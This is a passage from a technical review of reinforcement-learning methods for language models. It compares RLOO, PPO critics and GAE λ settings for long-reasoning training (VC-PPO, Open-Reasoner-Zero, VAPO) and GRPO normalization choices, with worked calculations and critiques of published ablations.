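The benefit of RLOO over a running-average baseline depends on how much rewards differ between prompts. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt score 5.5 and 4.5, two responses to a hard prompt score 1.5 and 0.5, and the running average is 3. REINFORCE with this baseline gives both easy responses positive advantages (2.5 and 1.5) and both hard ones negative advantages (−1.5 and −2.5). RLOO gives 1 and −1 within each pair, so the advantages depend only on how the two responses to the same prompt compare.

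RLOO's baseline is noisy too, because it averages only a few rewards. Let σ² be the variance of rewards among responses to one prompt, and τ² the variance of average rewards between prompts. If the size of the gradient is unrelated to the reward, the noise in an update from $k$ responses is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}{k} \ \text{ with a running average,} \qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{k-1} \ \text{ with RLOO}$$

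RLOO is less noisy when τ² exceeds σ²/(k − 1). With two responses per prompt, the variance between prompts must therefore exceed the variance between responses to the same prompt. With four responses, it only has to exceed a third of that variance.

With two responses per prompt, RLOO beat REINFORCE by 3.5 to 9.7 points, which suggests that a better baseline still helps after strong initialization. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that reducing variance is worthwhile when it adds no bias. The comparison is imperfect because RLOO generated more responses for the same number of training steps, and the team did not run PPO or REINFORCE with two or four responses per prompt. More responses did not always help either. On HH (Pythia), RLOO scored 47.6 with two and 43.7 with four.

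The paper also tests RLOO with noisy rewards and strong KL penalties. RLOO handled both better than RAFT because RAFT depends on ranking the best response correctly. These tests did not include PPO.

Li and colleagues had made a similar case in October 2023 with ReMax, another REINFORCE method without a critic. For each prompt, ReMax generates one sampled response and one greedy response, in which the policy always picks its most likely token. The greedy response's reward is the baseline:

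$$A = R(x, y) - R(x, y_{\text{greedy}})$$

A sampled response that scores 3 when the greedy one scores 2.5 gets an advantage of 0.5. Using the greedy score as the baseline adds no bias, but it requires generating an extra response that the policy never trains on, whereas RLOO trains on every response it generates. Ahmadian and colleagues said they chose RLOO for this efficiency.

### The case for keeping per-token credit

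In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) agreed with Ahmadian's team and Li's team that PPO, an algorithm for many-step problems, fits badly with a single reward at the end of a response. Those teams had responded by simplifying the algorithm, but Zhong and colleagues changed the reward so that every token received one.

The theoretical argument counts how many responses a learner must try before it finds the best one. With $A$ possible tokens and responses of length $H$, a learner that sees only whole-response rewards may need to try all $A^H$ responses. With a reward for each token, it can abandon a bad beginning without trying every continuation. If the best response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$ under a strong language model whose log-probabilities serve as the rewards, about $A^{\xi+1}$ responses are enough. For two tokens, three steps and $\xi = 1$, that means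 four responses instead of eight. The result shows the value of per-token rewards, which ordinary PPO doesn't have. PPO's critic must infer each token's contribution from final scores, so the theorem gives no direct reason to prefer PPO to REINFORCE.

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) first trains a model with DPO. It then rewards each token according to how much more probable it is under the DPO model than under the reference model, and optimizes these rewards with PPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, length-controlled win rates were 17.4% for DPO, 19.5% for ordinary PPO and 27.0% for RTO, all starting from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The per-token rewards also change a response's total reward, so the gain over PPO may not come only from assigning credit token by token. The comparison includes no REINFORCE or RLOO run, but PPO beat DPO, which again makes PPO's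 30-point deficit in the Cohere study look unusual.

### Hugging Face's reproduction of RLOO

RLOO became part of TRL four months after the Cohere paper. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) describes the new trainer and tests it on TL;DR with the supervised and reward models from the N+ study. With two responses per prompt, the 6.9-billion-parameter model won 78.7% of comparisons against the reference summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is higher than both of the Cohere team's RLOO results on TL;DR. The reproduction is only partly independent, because Ahmadian contributed code and his co-author Sara Hooker gave feedback on the article.

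Hugging Face's result for the same algorithm with two responses is 4.5 points higher than Cohere's. Differences in code, starting model and reward model can therefore matter more on this task than the choice between vanilla policy gradient and PPO, which are 2.8 points apart.

Hugging Face called RLOO's win rate competitive with PPO's, but put more emphasis on its efficiency. RLOO used 50 to 70% less GPU memory than PPO and ran two to three times as fast, which is a good reason to choose it even if a developer expects equal quality from the two algorithms.

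The trainer kept PPO's clipped loss, since its gradient equals that of REINFORCE when the probability ratio is 1. But the software used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and computed slightly different probabilities during generation and training. As a result, clipping unexpectedly removed the gradient for about 3% of each batch in PPO and 20 to 40% in RLOO, which clips one ratio for the whole response. Taking more gradient steps per batch did not change RLOO's figure much, so the developers attributed the clipping to rounding rather than real changes in the policy. Some of the clipping that the Cohere team counted may have had the same cause.

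Rounding errors can plausibly add up to this much. In the article's example, the token ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the logarithm of the ratio for a 50-token response has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √50, or about 0.35. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2 and equal numbers of positive and negative advantages, about 28% of responses would lose their gradient. The article also gives a response ratio of 12.2, but that figure was computed from ten generated tokens and only nine tokens from the training pass. Over the nine shared tokens, the ratio is about 0.98.

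### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* because they considered the tuning in the Cohere study limited. It covered seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, using 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on TL;DR and HH. Each algorithm got the same computing budget and a search over three values for each of three settings. REINFORCE with a baseline, GRPO, DPO, a DPO variant called IPO, and training on the best of several samples formed the top group, which did not include PPO. The DPO runs had an advantage over standard DPO because they generated new responses during training.

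This supports the Cohere team's practical advice, though the win rates are imprecise. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model judged 200 prompts per algorithm and was correct about 70% of the time. If its errors are random, a true win rate $w$ appears as 0.3 + 0.4$w$, so a true ten-point difference shrinks to four. The standard error of the difference between two algorithms is about five points as measured, or 12.5 points of true win rate. The win rates could therefore fail to reveal quite large differences, although the team also compared reward curves and word overlap with reference summaries.

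Spangher and colleagues suggested that PPO restrains the policy too much by combining clipping with a KL penalty. This is hard to reconcile with the Cohere result that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time. PPO also did best at the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁷, in two of the three tasks, which would be surprising if its updates were too cautious. For PPO, they tuned the learning rate, the KL coefficient and what appears to be a sampling temperature, but not λ or the critic's learning rate, the settings most likely to show whether a poor critic was hurting PPO's performance. A plain actor-critic method, which keeps a critic but not PPO's clipping, had reward curves similar to the top group's, so having a critic is not always a disadvantage.

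By 2026, researchers were comparing critic-free methods with one another. Hwang and Kim (2026) note in *PS-PPO* that these methods give every token in a response the same advantage. They argue that later tokens add little to the update when the beginning of the response already makes the outcome predictable. Their method draws a random cutoff for each response and computes gradients only up to that point.

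Dropping late tokens would normally bias the update. To prevent this, PS-PPO divides each remaining token's gradient by the probability $\xi_t$ that the cutoff falls at or after that token. A token that survives a quarter of the time counts four times as much when it does, so the average update stays the same. The division adds noise, so the method keeps tokens more often where the outcome is still uncertain and the gradient is likely to be large. It chooses the probabilities to minimize

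$$\sum_t \frac{w_t}{\xi_t} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t \xi_t = B, \qquad 1 \ge \xi_1 \ge \xi_2 \ge \dots > 0$$

where $w_t$ estimates how much token $t$ contributes to the noise and $B$ is the average number of tokens to keep. Without the ordering constraint, the best $\xi_t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{w_t}$.

Most of the experiments concern mathematics, but one set uses prompts from the HH data and a learned reward model. The table gives the average reward over three runs. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

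| Method | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.08 | 4.71 |
| RLOO | 4.89 | 5.94 |
| GRPO | 5.29 | 6.36 |
| Dr. GRPO | 5.61 | 6.82 |
| PS-PPO | 6.02 | 7.00 |
| DAPO | 6.18 | 7.12 |

For the Llama model, PS-PPO came close to DAPO's reward after 4.4 hours of training, compared with 11.3 for DAPO, and used 46 gigabytes of memory at its peak, compared with 78. RLOO scored lowest of all the trained methods on this task for both models. The comparison doesn't include PPO with a critic, so it can't settle the dispute the Cohere paper began. It also measures performance only by reward.

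With eight responses per prompt, the advantages in RLOO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a constant factor of 8/7, which is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.7 to 0.9 points of reward between them. The gap probably comes from other differences in the training programs, such as how they clip ratios, apply the KL penalty or average the loss over tokens.

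## PPO for long reasoning and the repair of the critic

In 2025, PPO's default settings did badly at training reasoning models, whose responses can run to thousands of tokens. These models write out their working before they answer, and the only reward comes at the end, when a program checks the final answer. When ByteDance researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with ordinary PPO, it solved only about 5% of the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model with GRPO, which has no critic.

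Two teams published remedies in March 2025. Researchers at StepFun and Tsinghua University set λ to 1, which makes the critic's errors nearly harmless. The ByteDance team repaired the critic so that PPO could keep using it.

### Why responses became shorter

The ByteDance diagnosis comes from *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), where CoT means chain of thought, the written working. The team fine-tuned the Qwen model on a few dozen examples of the desired format, then ran PPO with λ at 0.95 and a critic copied from a reward model. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Responses soon became much shorter and less accurate. The answer checker did not reward brevity, so the team examined the advantages and found that tokens near the beginning of a response tended to get higher advantages.

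They traced this to how the critic was initialized. A reward model is trained to score only complete responses and tends to give unfinished text a low score, as Huang and colleagues had also seen. A critic copied from such a model predicts values that are too low early in a response, and its predictions rise as the response nears completion, whether or not the reasoning is good. GAE treats each rise as a token doing better than expected, and early tokens have more of these rises after them.

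Yuan and colleagues give little detail on how high early advantages lead to short responses. The mechanism may be the same one that could explain PPO's short answers in *Back to Basics*. At λ = 0.95, an advantage effectively covers only the next 20 tokens or so, so an ending that beats the critic's prediction counts far more if it comes immediately than if it comes thousands of tokens later. If the critic's prediction is too low, even a wrong answer can get a positive advantage. For example, if the critic predicts −1.5 and the policy stops with a wrong answer, which has a reward of −1, the end-of-sequence token gets an advantage of −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5. At λ = 1 it still gets 0.5, but continuing to a correct answer gets 1 − (−1.5) = 2.5.

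More training does not quickly correct the critic, because λ also affects what it learns from. With a discount factor of 1, its target at token $t$ is

$$\hat G_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \delta_{t+k}$$

and the final reward reaches a token $n$ steps earlier with a weight of $\lambda^n$. For a token 100 steps before the end, that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The other 99.4% of the target consists of the critic's own later predictions. At 1,000 steps the weight is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

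The reward can still reach early tokens indirectly. The critic first learns to predict it near the end of a response, and later updates carry those predictions further back. But each update carries them only about 20 tokens, so correcting the prediction 5,000 tokens from the end might take about 250 updates, unless the network generalizes from late positions to early ones. Until then, the policy trains on advantages computed from the uncorrected predictions.

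### Setting λ to 1 and dropping the KL penalty

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems with a very plain version of PPO. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and skipped supervised fine-tuning. A response earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise, with no extra reward for following the format. They set λ and the discount factor to 1, left out the KL penalty, and kept ordinary clipping with a range of 0.2.

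With these settings, the advantage and the critic's loss reduce to

$$\hat A_t = R - V(s_t), \qquad L^{\text{VF}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s_t) - R\big)^2$$

The final reward counts in full at every token, and the critic learns directly from it. The critic serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. Apart from clipping, the policy update is the same as the vanilla policy gradient in *Back to Basics*. The critic also starts from the base model, so it does not inherit a reward model's low scores for unfinished text.

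| Change to the recipe | Result |
|---|---|
| λ of 0.95 | Reward rose much more slowly and response length collapsed |
| Discount factor below 1 | Shorter responses, weaker final performance |
| KL penalty, in the reward or as a separate loss | Slower training, lower benchmark scores |
| 7,500 training problems from the MATH dataset, where the recipe uses 57,000 mixed problems | Reward and response length levelled off early |

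The λ comparison ran for 200 steps, and average response length stayed at or below about 1,200 tokens. The default of 0.95 therefore failed well before responses became very long, as expected from the reward-decay arithmetic. Hu and colleagues published curves for two values of λ and appear to have changed it for the policy and the critic together, so the test doesn't show which one needed the higher value. In the first version of the paper, they also varied λ and the KL loss on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, and λ = 1 with no KL loss was again the most stable combination.

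The discount factor and λ both shrink distant rewards in the GAE formula, but a discount factor below 1 also changes the training objective. λ changes only how the trainer estimates an advantage, and with a perfect critic any value would be correct on average. With a discount factor of 0.999, a correct answer is worth 0.37 of its full reward after 1,000 tokens and 0.05 after 3,000. The best policy under that objective may cut short the working that long problems need, even with a perfect critic.

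Hu and colleagues removed the KL penalty, although the main finding of PPO-max was that the penalty did more for stability than anything else. The difference in reward probably explains the conflicting results. Zheng and colleagues trained against a learned reward model with errors a policy could exploit, while an answer checker leaves far less to exploit. Yuan and colleagues gave this reason for setting their own KL coefficient to zero. Hu and colleagues agree, and add that the penalty may hold back exploration and that dropping it saves the memory needed for a reference model. They tested the change on the 7-billion-parameter model. Because a penalty inside the reward changes the training reward itself, they also compared accuracy on three benchmarks, and training without the penalty did best.

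Training without a penalty did not seem to reduce the model's general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 83.3% to 84.9%, and on the harder MMLU-Pro it rose from 55.1% to 74.4%. Like the training problems, both tests have answers a program can check, so the scores are weak evidence about conversation or writing style.

In the data comparison, the larger set also mixed in competition mathematics and logic puzzles, and the team had filtered out problems that were nearly always or nearly never solved. The larger set's advantage could therefore come from size, variety or difficulty. In another test in the first version, fully on-policy training gave higher rewards and longer responses than taking several gradient steps per batch. That fits the pilot runs of *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, although those used a learned reward model and short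 chats.

The 32-billion-parameter model reached 48.1% on AIME 2024, slightly above DeepSeek's 47.0%, with a tenth as many training steps. The two teams used different training data and batch sizes, so step counts are a poor measure of efficiency. Still, the result is strong evidence that PPO can train a long-reasoning model without special repairs to the critic, provided λ is 1.

### What the critic adds at λ = 1

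Hu and colleagues chose PPO over GRPO because they considered its advantages more reliable. In their account, the critic assigns a low value to harmful patterns such as repetitive loops, while GRPO does not distinguish a sound correct response from one that contains a loop and happens to end correctly. They supported this by computing the advantages GRPO would have assigned to responses that PPO had generated. This compares the two formulas on the same responses, but it doesn't show how a GRPO policy would have developed, because that policy would soon have generated different ones. They cite reports in an online discussion for their claim that GRPO training eventually collapses.

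Their formula also limits what the critic can do. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.6 until a response falls into a loop and 0.1 from then on, and the group's average reward is 0.4. For simplicity, this example omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Final answer | Token that starts the loop, PPO | Tokens inside the loop, PPO | Every token, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
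| Correct | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

PPO puts most of the blame for a wrong answer on the token that started the loop, as intended. But when the answer is correct, PPO gives the tokens inside the loop more credit than GRPO does, because the final reward is higher than the critic predicted at those tokens. The critic does not, by itself, stop training from reinforcing a loop in a correct response. At λ = 1, the critic leaves the average update unchanged and can only reduce its noise. If PPO did train more stably than GRPO, lower noise could explain the difference, as could GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

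The comparison with DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, is also uneven. Hu and colleagues tested the released DAPO model with their own program. It scored 48.3% on AIME 2024, about the same as their own model, but only 16.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, where guessing would score about 25%. A model that solves nearly half of AIME is unlikely to do worse than guessing for lack of knowledge, so the program probably failed to read its answers.

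*TPPO* (2026), which proposes a different way to train the critic, also provides direct evidence that critics misjudge individual steps. It compares a PPO critic's predictions with estimates made by repeatedly completing the response from the same point. In one example with λ and the discount factor set to 1, the critic predicted that expected reward rose by 0.036 across a step, while the sampled estimates fell. This error reversed which of two points in the response got the higher advantage.

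### Pretraining the critic and giving it a separate λ

Setting λ to 1 loses the noise reduction that bootstrapping provides. To keep it, Yuan and colleagues developed value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), which changes how the critic learns.

The first change is to train the critic before the policy. The trainer freezes the policy, samples responses from it, and fits the critic to the rewards those responses receive. When the loss levels off, the trainer saves the critic as the starting point for the main run. PPO-max had included a similar step. In the ByteDance runs, the critic's loss fell quickly, then slowly. The team interpreted the fast stage as the critic learning the range of the rewards, and the slow stage as it learning which tokens make success more likely.

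The length of the critic's pretraining seems to matter, although the evidence is weak. After 100 steps of PPO, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspected that the critic had overfitted by step 150. But a year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the 5-point decline is only one and a half problems, and two runs with identical settings might differ by as much.

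The other change is decoupled GAE, which uses different values of λ to compute the critic's targets and the policy's advantages from the same responses. The critic's targets use λ = 1, so that the reward reaches every token in full, while the advantages use a lower value such as 0.95. Regression can average out noise in the critic's targets, but noise in the advantages directly affects the policy's updates.

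Lowering λ could greatly reduce the noise in the advantage. If the critic is accurate, its one-step errors are uncorrelated. If they are also equal in size, the variance of the advantage is proportional to $\sum_k \lambda^{2k}$. For a token 5,000 steps from the end, this sum is 5,000 at λ = 1, about 50 at λ = 0.99 and about 10 at λ = 0.95. A real critic is less accurate, and the advantage also includes its errors.

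Yuan and colleagues argue that training the critic with a different λ from the policy's introduces no additional bias into the policy gradient. Their derivation removes the term $-V(s_t)$, which is a baseline that adds no bias, but the critic's later predictions remain in the formula whenever the policy's λ is below 1, so errors in them still bias the gradient. Decoupling the two λs helps because a critic trained on observed rewards should be wrong less often.

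The table combines their tests on AIME, all with a limit of about 8,000 tokens on prompt and response together.

| Method | Critic pretraining | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | Correct per attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 | 36.7 |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 | 70.0 |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 | 73.3 |
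| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 | 76.7 |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 1 | 29.4 | 66.7 |
| GRPO | No critic | – | – | 35.8 | 63.0 |

Lowering the policy's λ from 1 to 0.99 raised accuracy by 12.5 points, and lowering it further to 0.95 made little difference. This is the best evidence for letting the policy rely on a repaired critic. Part of the gain may come from faster learning, which was the team's stated reason for a lower λ, so a longer run at λ = 1 might have closed some of the gap.

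The experiment is less informative about the two repairs separately. Yuan and colleagues write that removing either one lowered performance, but their component table has no row for separate policy and critic λs without pretraining. The row labeled as lacking decoupled GAE has the same AIME and GPQA scores as the λ = 1 run. They seem to have undone the decoupling by raising the policy's λ to 1, whereas the default they criticize is 0.95 for both policy and critic. The table also has no row for a pretrained critic with 0.95 for both, which would test the reward-decay diagnosis directly.

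The jump from 5.6% to 29.4% combines the effects of the pretraining, λ = 1 for the critic and λ = 1 for the policy. Hu and colleagues got long reasoning to work with λ = 1 without reporting a repair of this kind, so λ alone may account for a good part of the jump.

The paper's introduction reports an improvement from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the first figure comes from runs limited to 8,000 tokens and the second evidently from a run with twice that limit. At the longer limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%. The two methods scored about the same on GPQA (48.8% for VC-PPO and 49.4% for GRPO) and on Codeforces programming problems (12.8% and 12.6%). VC-PPO may have led only in mathematics because most of the training problems were mathematical.

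### A λ that grows with the response

A month later, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, pointed out that a fixed λ suits only one range of response lengths. At 0.95, a token's advantage depends mostly on the next 20 tokens. That covers a fair part of a 100-token answer and almost nothing of a 10,000-token one. They made this horizon proportional to the length $H$ of the response:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \lambda^k = \frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha H \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

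The paper sets α = 0.05, so the horizon is 5% of the response length. For a response of 1,000 tokens, $\alpha H$ is 50 and λ is 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. For 10,000 tokens, $\alpha H$ is 500 and λ is 0.998.

| λ | Horizon in tokens | Weight of the final reward 100 tokens before the end | Weight at the start of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, fixed (1,000 tokens) | 20 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.98, adaptive (1,000 tokens) | 50 | 0.13 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
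| 0.998, adaptive (10,000 tokens) | 500 | 0.82 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The formula gives the old default of 0.95 at 400 tokens and lower values for shorter responses. Below 20 tokens the result is negative, so an implementation needs a lower limit on it, although reasoning models seldom write responses that short.

The last column shows how much the policy still depends on the critic. For long responses, the reward's weight at the first token is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or $e^{-20}$ here, whatever the length. Halfway through the response, it is $e^{-10}$, about 0.00005. The reward has a significant influence only over the last tenth or so of the response. Before that, the policy learns from changes in the critic's predictions. The critic is trained at λ = 1, so it gets the full reward.

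### VAPO's leave-one-out results

*VAPO* adds seven changes to PPO. Besides the length-adaptive λ, it takes critic pretraining and decoupled GAE from VC-PPO, and the other four are as follows:

- Clip-higher, from DAPO, raises the upper edge of the clipping band from 1.2 to 1.28, which leaves more room for unlikely tokens to become more probable.
- The token-level loss, also from DAPO, averages over all tokens in a batch, so that tokens in long responses count as much as those in short ones.
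- The positive-example loss adds next-token training on the policy's own correct responses, with a weight of 0.1.
- Group sampling draws 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, where the PPO baseline drew one response to each of 8,192.

The team trained Qwen2.5 32B without supervised fine-tuning, then removed each change from the full recipe in turn. Each score is the average accuracy over 32 attempts at the AIME 2024 problems.

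| Version | Accuracy (%) | Drop from full recipe (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 | – |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 | 49 |
| Without decoupled GAE | 33 | 27 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45 | 15 |
| Without clip-higher | 46 | 14 |
| Without token-level loss | 53 | 7 |
| Without positive-example loss | 54 | 6 |
| Without group sampling | 55 | 5 |
| Plain PPO | 5 | 55 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the larger drops. With 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, random variation in the answers gives a score a standard error of at most 1.6 points. Differences between training runs add to this error. The team repeated the full recipe three times and reached peaks of 60 to 61%, so it is quite reproducible, but they report only one score for each reduced version, and an unstable version could vary much more from run to run. The three smallest drops, of one and a half to two problems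 each, are the least certain.

The seven drops add up to 123 points, but the full recipe gained 55 over plain PPO. The sum can exceed the total gain because the parts depend on each other. Without critic pretraining, responses collapse to a few tokens of reasoning, so a λ designed for long responses has none to act on. The 49-point drop from removing pretraining therefore includes whatever the other six changes can no longer contribute. It doesn't measure what pretraining alone would add to plain PPO, which none of the runs tested.

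A small drop is ambiguous for a different reason, because another component may partly compensate for the one removed. The token-level loss and the length-adaptive λ may do this for each other, since both improve training on long responses. If so, the drops of 7 and 15 points understate their combined effect. The table covers nine of the 128 possible combinations of components. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, lists how the components interact among the questions that VAPO leaves open.

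Some removals are also hard to define, since the length-adaptive λ applies only to the policy and requires the critic to have a separate λ. Yue and colleagues attribute the 27-point drop to the reward decaying as it propagates back through the response without decoupling, which implies that they trained the critic with a λ below 1. In the VC-PPO paper, the version "without decoupled GAE" apparently kept the critic's λ at 1 and raised the policy's λ to match. The two ablations have the same name but make opposite changes, so their drops of 27 and 12.5 points cannot be compared.

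It is similarly unclear whether the 15-point gain from the length-adaptive λ requires adapting λ to each response or only raising it. The comparison was probably with a fixed 0.95, the value VC-PPO had used, and the VAPO table includes no run at a fixed 0.99, 0.998 or 1. In the VC-PPO experiments, raising the policy's λ from 0.95 to 0.99 gained less than a point. Those tests capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, so VAPO's longer responses could explain part of the difference.

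A later ByteDance recipe, described in *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Fan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), did not use the adaptive formula. It started from the same base model, kept the policy's λ at 0.95, trained the critic on observed returns, and reached 62% on AIME 2024. The method, T-PPO, also stops generation after every 8,000 tokens, updates the policy on the unfinished responses, and continues them in the next round, up to 24,000 tokens. The experiments compare T-PPO with other complete algorithms, so they do not isolate the effect of λ or any other component. The high score with a fixed λ does show that the adaptive λ is not necessary in every recipe.

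T-PPO is also an extreme test of the critic. For an unfinished response, the trainer assumes that the value after the last generated token equals the value before it, which sets the last one-step error to zero. The policy can then train on the first 8,000 tokens of a long response before any reward exists, using only changes in the critic's predictions. This would be unlikely to work if the critic had learned nothing about partial solutions.

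### Whether the two answers conflict

Open-Reasoner-Zero and VAPO both use λ = 1 for the critic. For a response of 10,000 tokens, Open-Reasoner-Zero also uses λ = 1 for the policy, while VAPO uses 0.998. This small difference compounds over thousands of tokens, so the final reward has full weight at the first token with λ = 1 and practically none with 0.998. Open-Reasoner-Zero uses the critic to reduce noise, while VAPO uses it to decide which tokens deserve credit. Open-Reasoner-Zero's setting is the limit of VAPO's formula as α goes to infinity.

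Differences between the critics could explain the conflicting results. Open-Reasoner-Zero did badly at λ = 0.95 with an uncalibrated critic, while VC-PPO did well at λ = 0.99 with a calibrated one. Lowering λ gives the critic's predictions more weight, which should help when they are good and hurt when they are bad. The importance of pretraining the critic also depends on λ. When λ is below 1, a bad critic can steer the policy toward short responses, so removing pretraining severely hurt VAPO. Open-Reasoner-Zero could do without pretraining at λ = 1 because a bad critic only adds noise there.

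The remaining disagreement is over how well λ = 1 works for the policy once the critic is sound. Hu and colleagues argue that large-scale training supplies enough data to average out the noise, so there is no reason to accept any bias. In the VC-PPO tests, λ = 1 was the worst of the four values and scored 6 points below GRPO, which also doesn't bootstrap. Neither team ran the other's configuration. Batch size could explain the disagreement, since noise matters less in a larger batch, but so could the reward scale, the starting model or the length of training.

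The final scores don't show how much relying on the critic helps. Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.1% on AIME 2024 and VC-PPO reached 48.8%, but they used different training data. VAPO's 60% is clearly higher, but VAPO also includes clip-higher, and removing that alone lowered its score by 14 points, more than its entire lead over Open-Reasoner-Zero. Varying α within one recipe, from 0.05 up to the point where λ is effectively 1, would show how much of the lead comes from relying on the critic.

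For a developer, λ = 1 is the safer starting point because it needs no pretrained critic and tolerates a poor one, but it may not be enough in every setting. *SPPO* (2026), which treats the whole response as one action, reports that standard PPO struggled to improve consistently on its base models, and attributes this to the instability of GAE when rewards are sparse. Lowering the policy's λ makes sense only after checking that the critic predicts outcomes well on partial responses. Much of the work that *S3AC* (2026) reviews tries to improve these predictions, for instance by sampling extra continuations or combining several critics.

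## Normalization and loss averaging once the critic is gone

Many reasoning recipes avoid the critic's problems by using GRPO or a variant. Developers still have to choose how to scale the advantages, how to average the loss over tokens, how wide to make the clipping band, and what to do with responses that reach the length limit.

### The Alibaba experiments

By mid-2025, published recipes gave conflicting advice on several of these choices. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared them under equal conditions in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, using a single program to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained both base models and aligned ones, which had already gone through post-training. Their baseline combined PPO's loss with whole-response advantages and had no critic or KL penalty. Each batch held eight responses to each of 128 prompts, with a limit of about 8,000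 tokens per response.

The team built easy, medium and hard training sets of 5,000 mathematics problems each and tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks. They removed many true-or-false problems because a model can get those right with faulty reasoning.

The results are smoothed training curves without a table of final scores, and the published configuration lists one random seed. The shaded bands around the curves show variation within a single run rather than between runs. Aligned models gained only about 2% in accuracy from training, which makes it hard to rank techniques on them.

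### Group and batch normalization

Group normalization subtracts the mean reward of the responses to one prompt and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Batch normalization uses the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all 1,024 responses. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation scales every advantage in an update by the same factor, whereas dividing by each group's own standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

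Suppose one of eight responses to a hard prompt is correct, and four of eight responses to a moderate prompt are correct. A correct response gets a reward of 1, and a wrong one gets 0.

| | One of eight correct | Four of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Advantages without division (correct, wrong) | 0.875, −0.125 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Group standard deviation | 0.354 | 0.535 |
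| Advantages with division (correct, wrong) | 2.47, −0.35 | 0.94, −0.94 |
| Sum of squared advantages without division | 0.875 | 2 |
| Sum of squared advantages with division | 7 | 7 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight. Dividing by eight would make the normalized advantages 7% larger for both prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the hard prompt's advantages by 2.83 and the moderate prompt's by 1.87, so the hard prompt gains 51% in relative weight. A prompt with seven correct responses gains just as much, because its standard deviation is also 0.354. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives 51% as the largest possible difference for groups of eight with right-or-wrong rewards. By the same formula, the limit for groups of 16 is about 107%.

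The Alibaba team found that group normalization worked reliably at every reward scale, while batch normalization gave steadier improvement with larger rewards. The effect of scale is puzzling because, with only two possible rewards, any change in their values is linear, and both formulas cancel linear changes, as advantage whitening does in PPO. The differences probably came from another part of the program or from chance variation between single runs.

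The team next tested batch normalization with and without dividing by the standard deviation. On easy data the policy soon answered nearly everything correctly, so the standard deviation shrank, and dividing by it destabilized training. At 99% accuracy, for example, the batch's standard deviation is about 0.1, so the division makes every advantage ten times larger. Leaving out the division made training more stable and improved accuracy. On hard data the rewards stayed varied and the division made little difference.

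Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation did better than full group normalization on both base models. The team attributes this to smaller gradients, but that can't fully explain the result for right-or-wrong rewards. Once overall accuracy passes about 85%, the batch's standard deviation falls below 0.354, the minimum for a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, and dividing by it produces larger advantages than group normalization would. The method may have worked better because it leaves the relative weights of the prompts unchanged. The test compared two ways of dividing, so it doesn't show whether either is better than not dividing.

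### The argument for not dividing

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that GRPO should not divide by the standard deviation at all, because doing so gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves. They also objected to dividing each response's loss by its length. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions, which restores the ordinary policy gradient with the group's average reward as a baseline.

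The effect of the standard deviation follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the fraction of correct responses in a group, and $\Delta$ the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses minus that of the wrong ones. The average update from the prompt is

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta \ \text{ without division,} \qquad \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\Delta \ \text{ with division}$$

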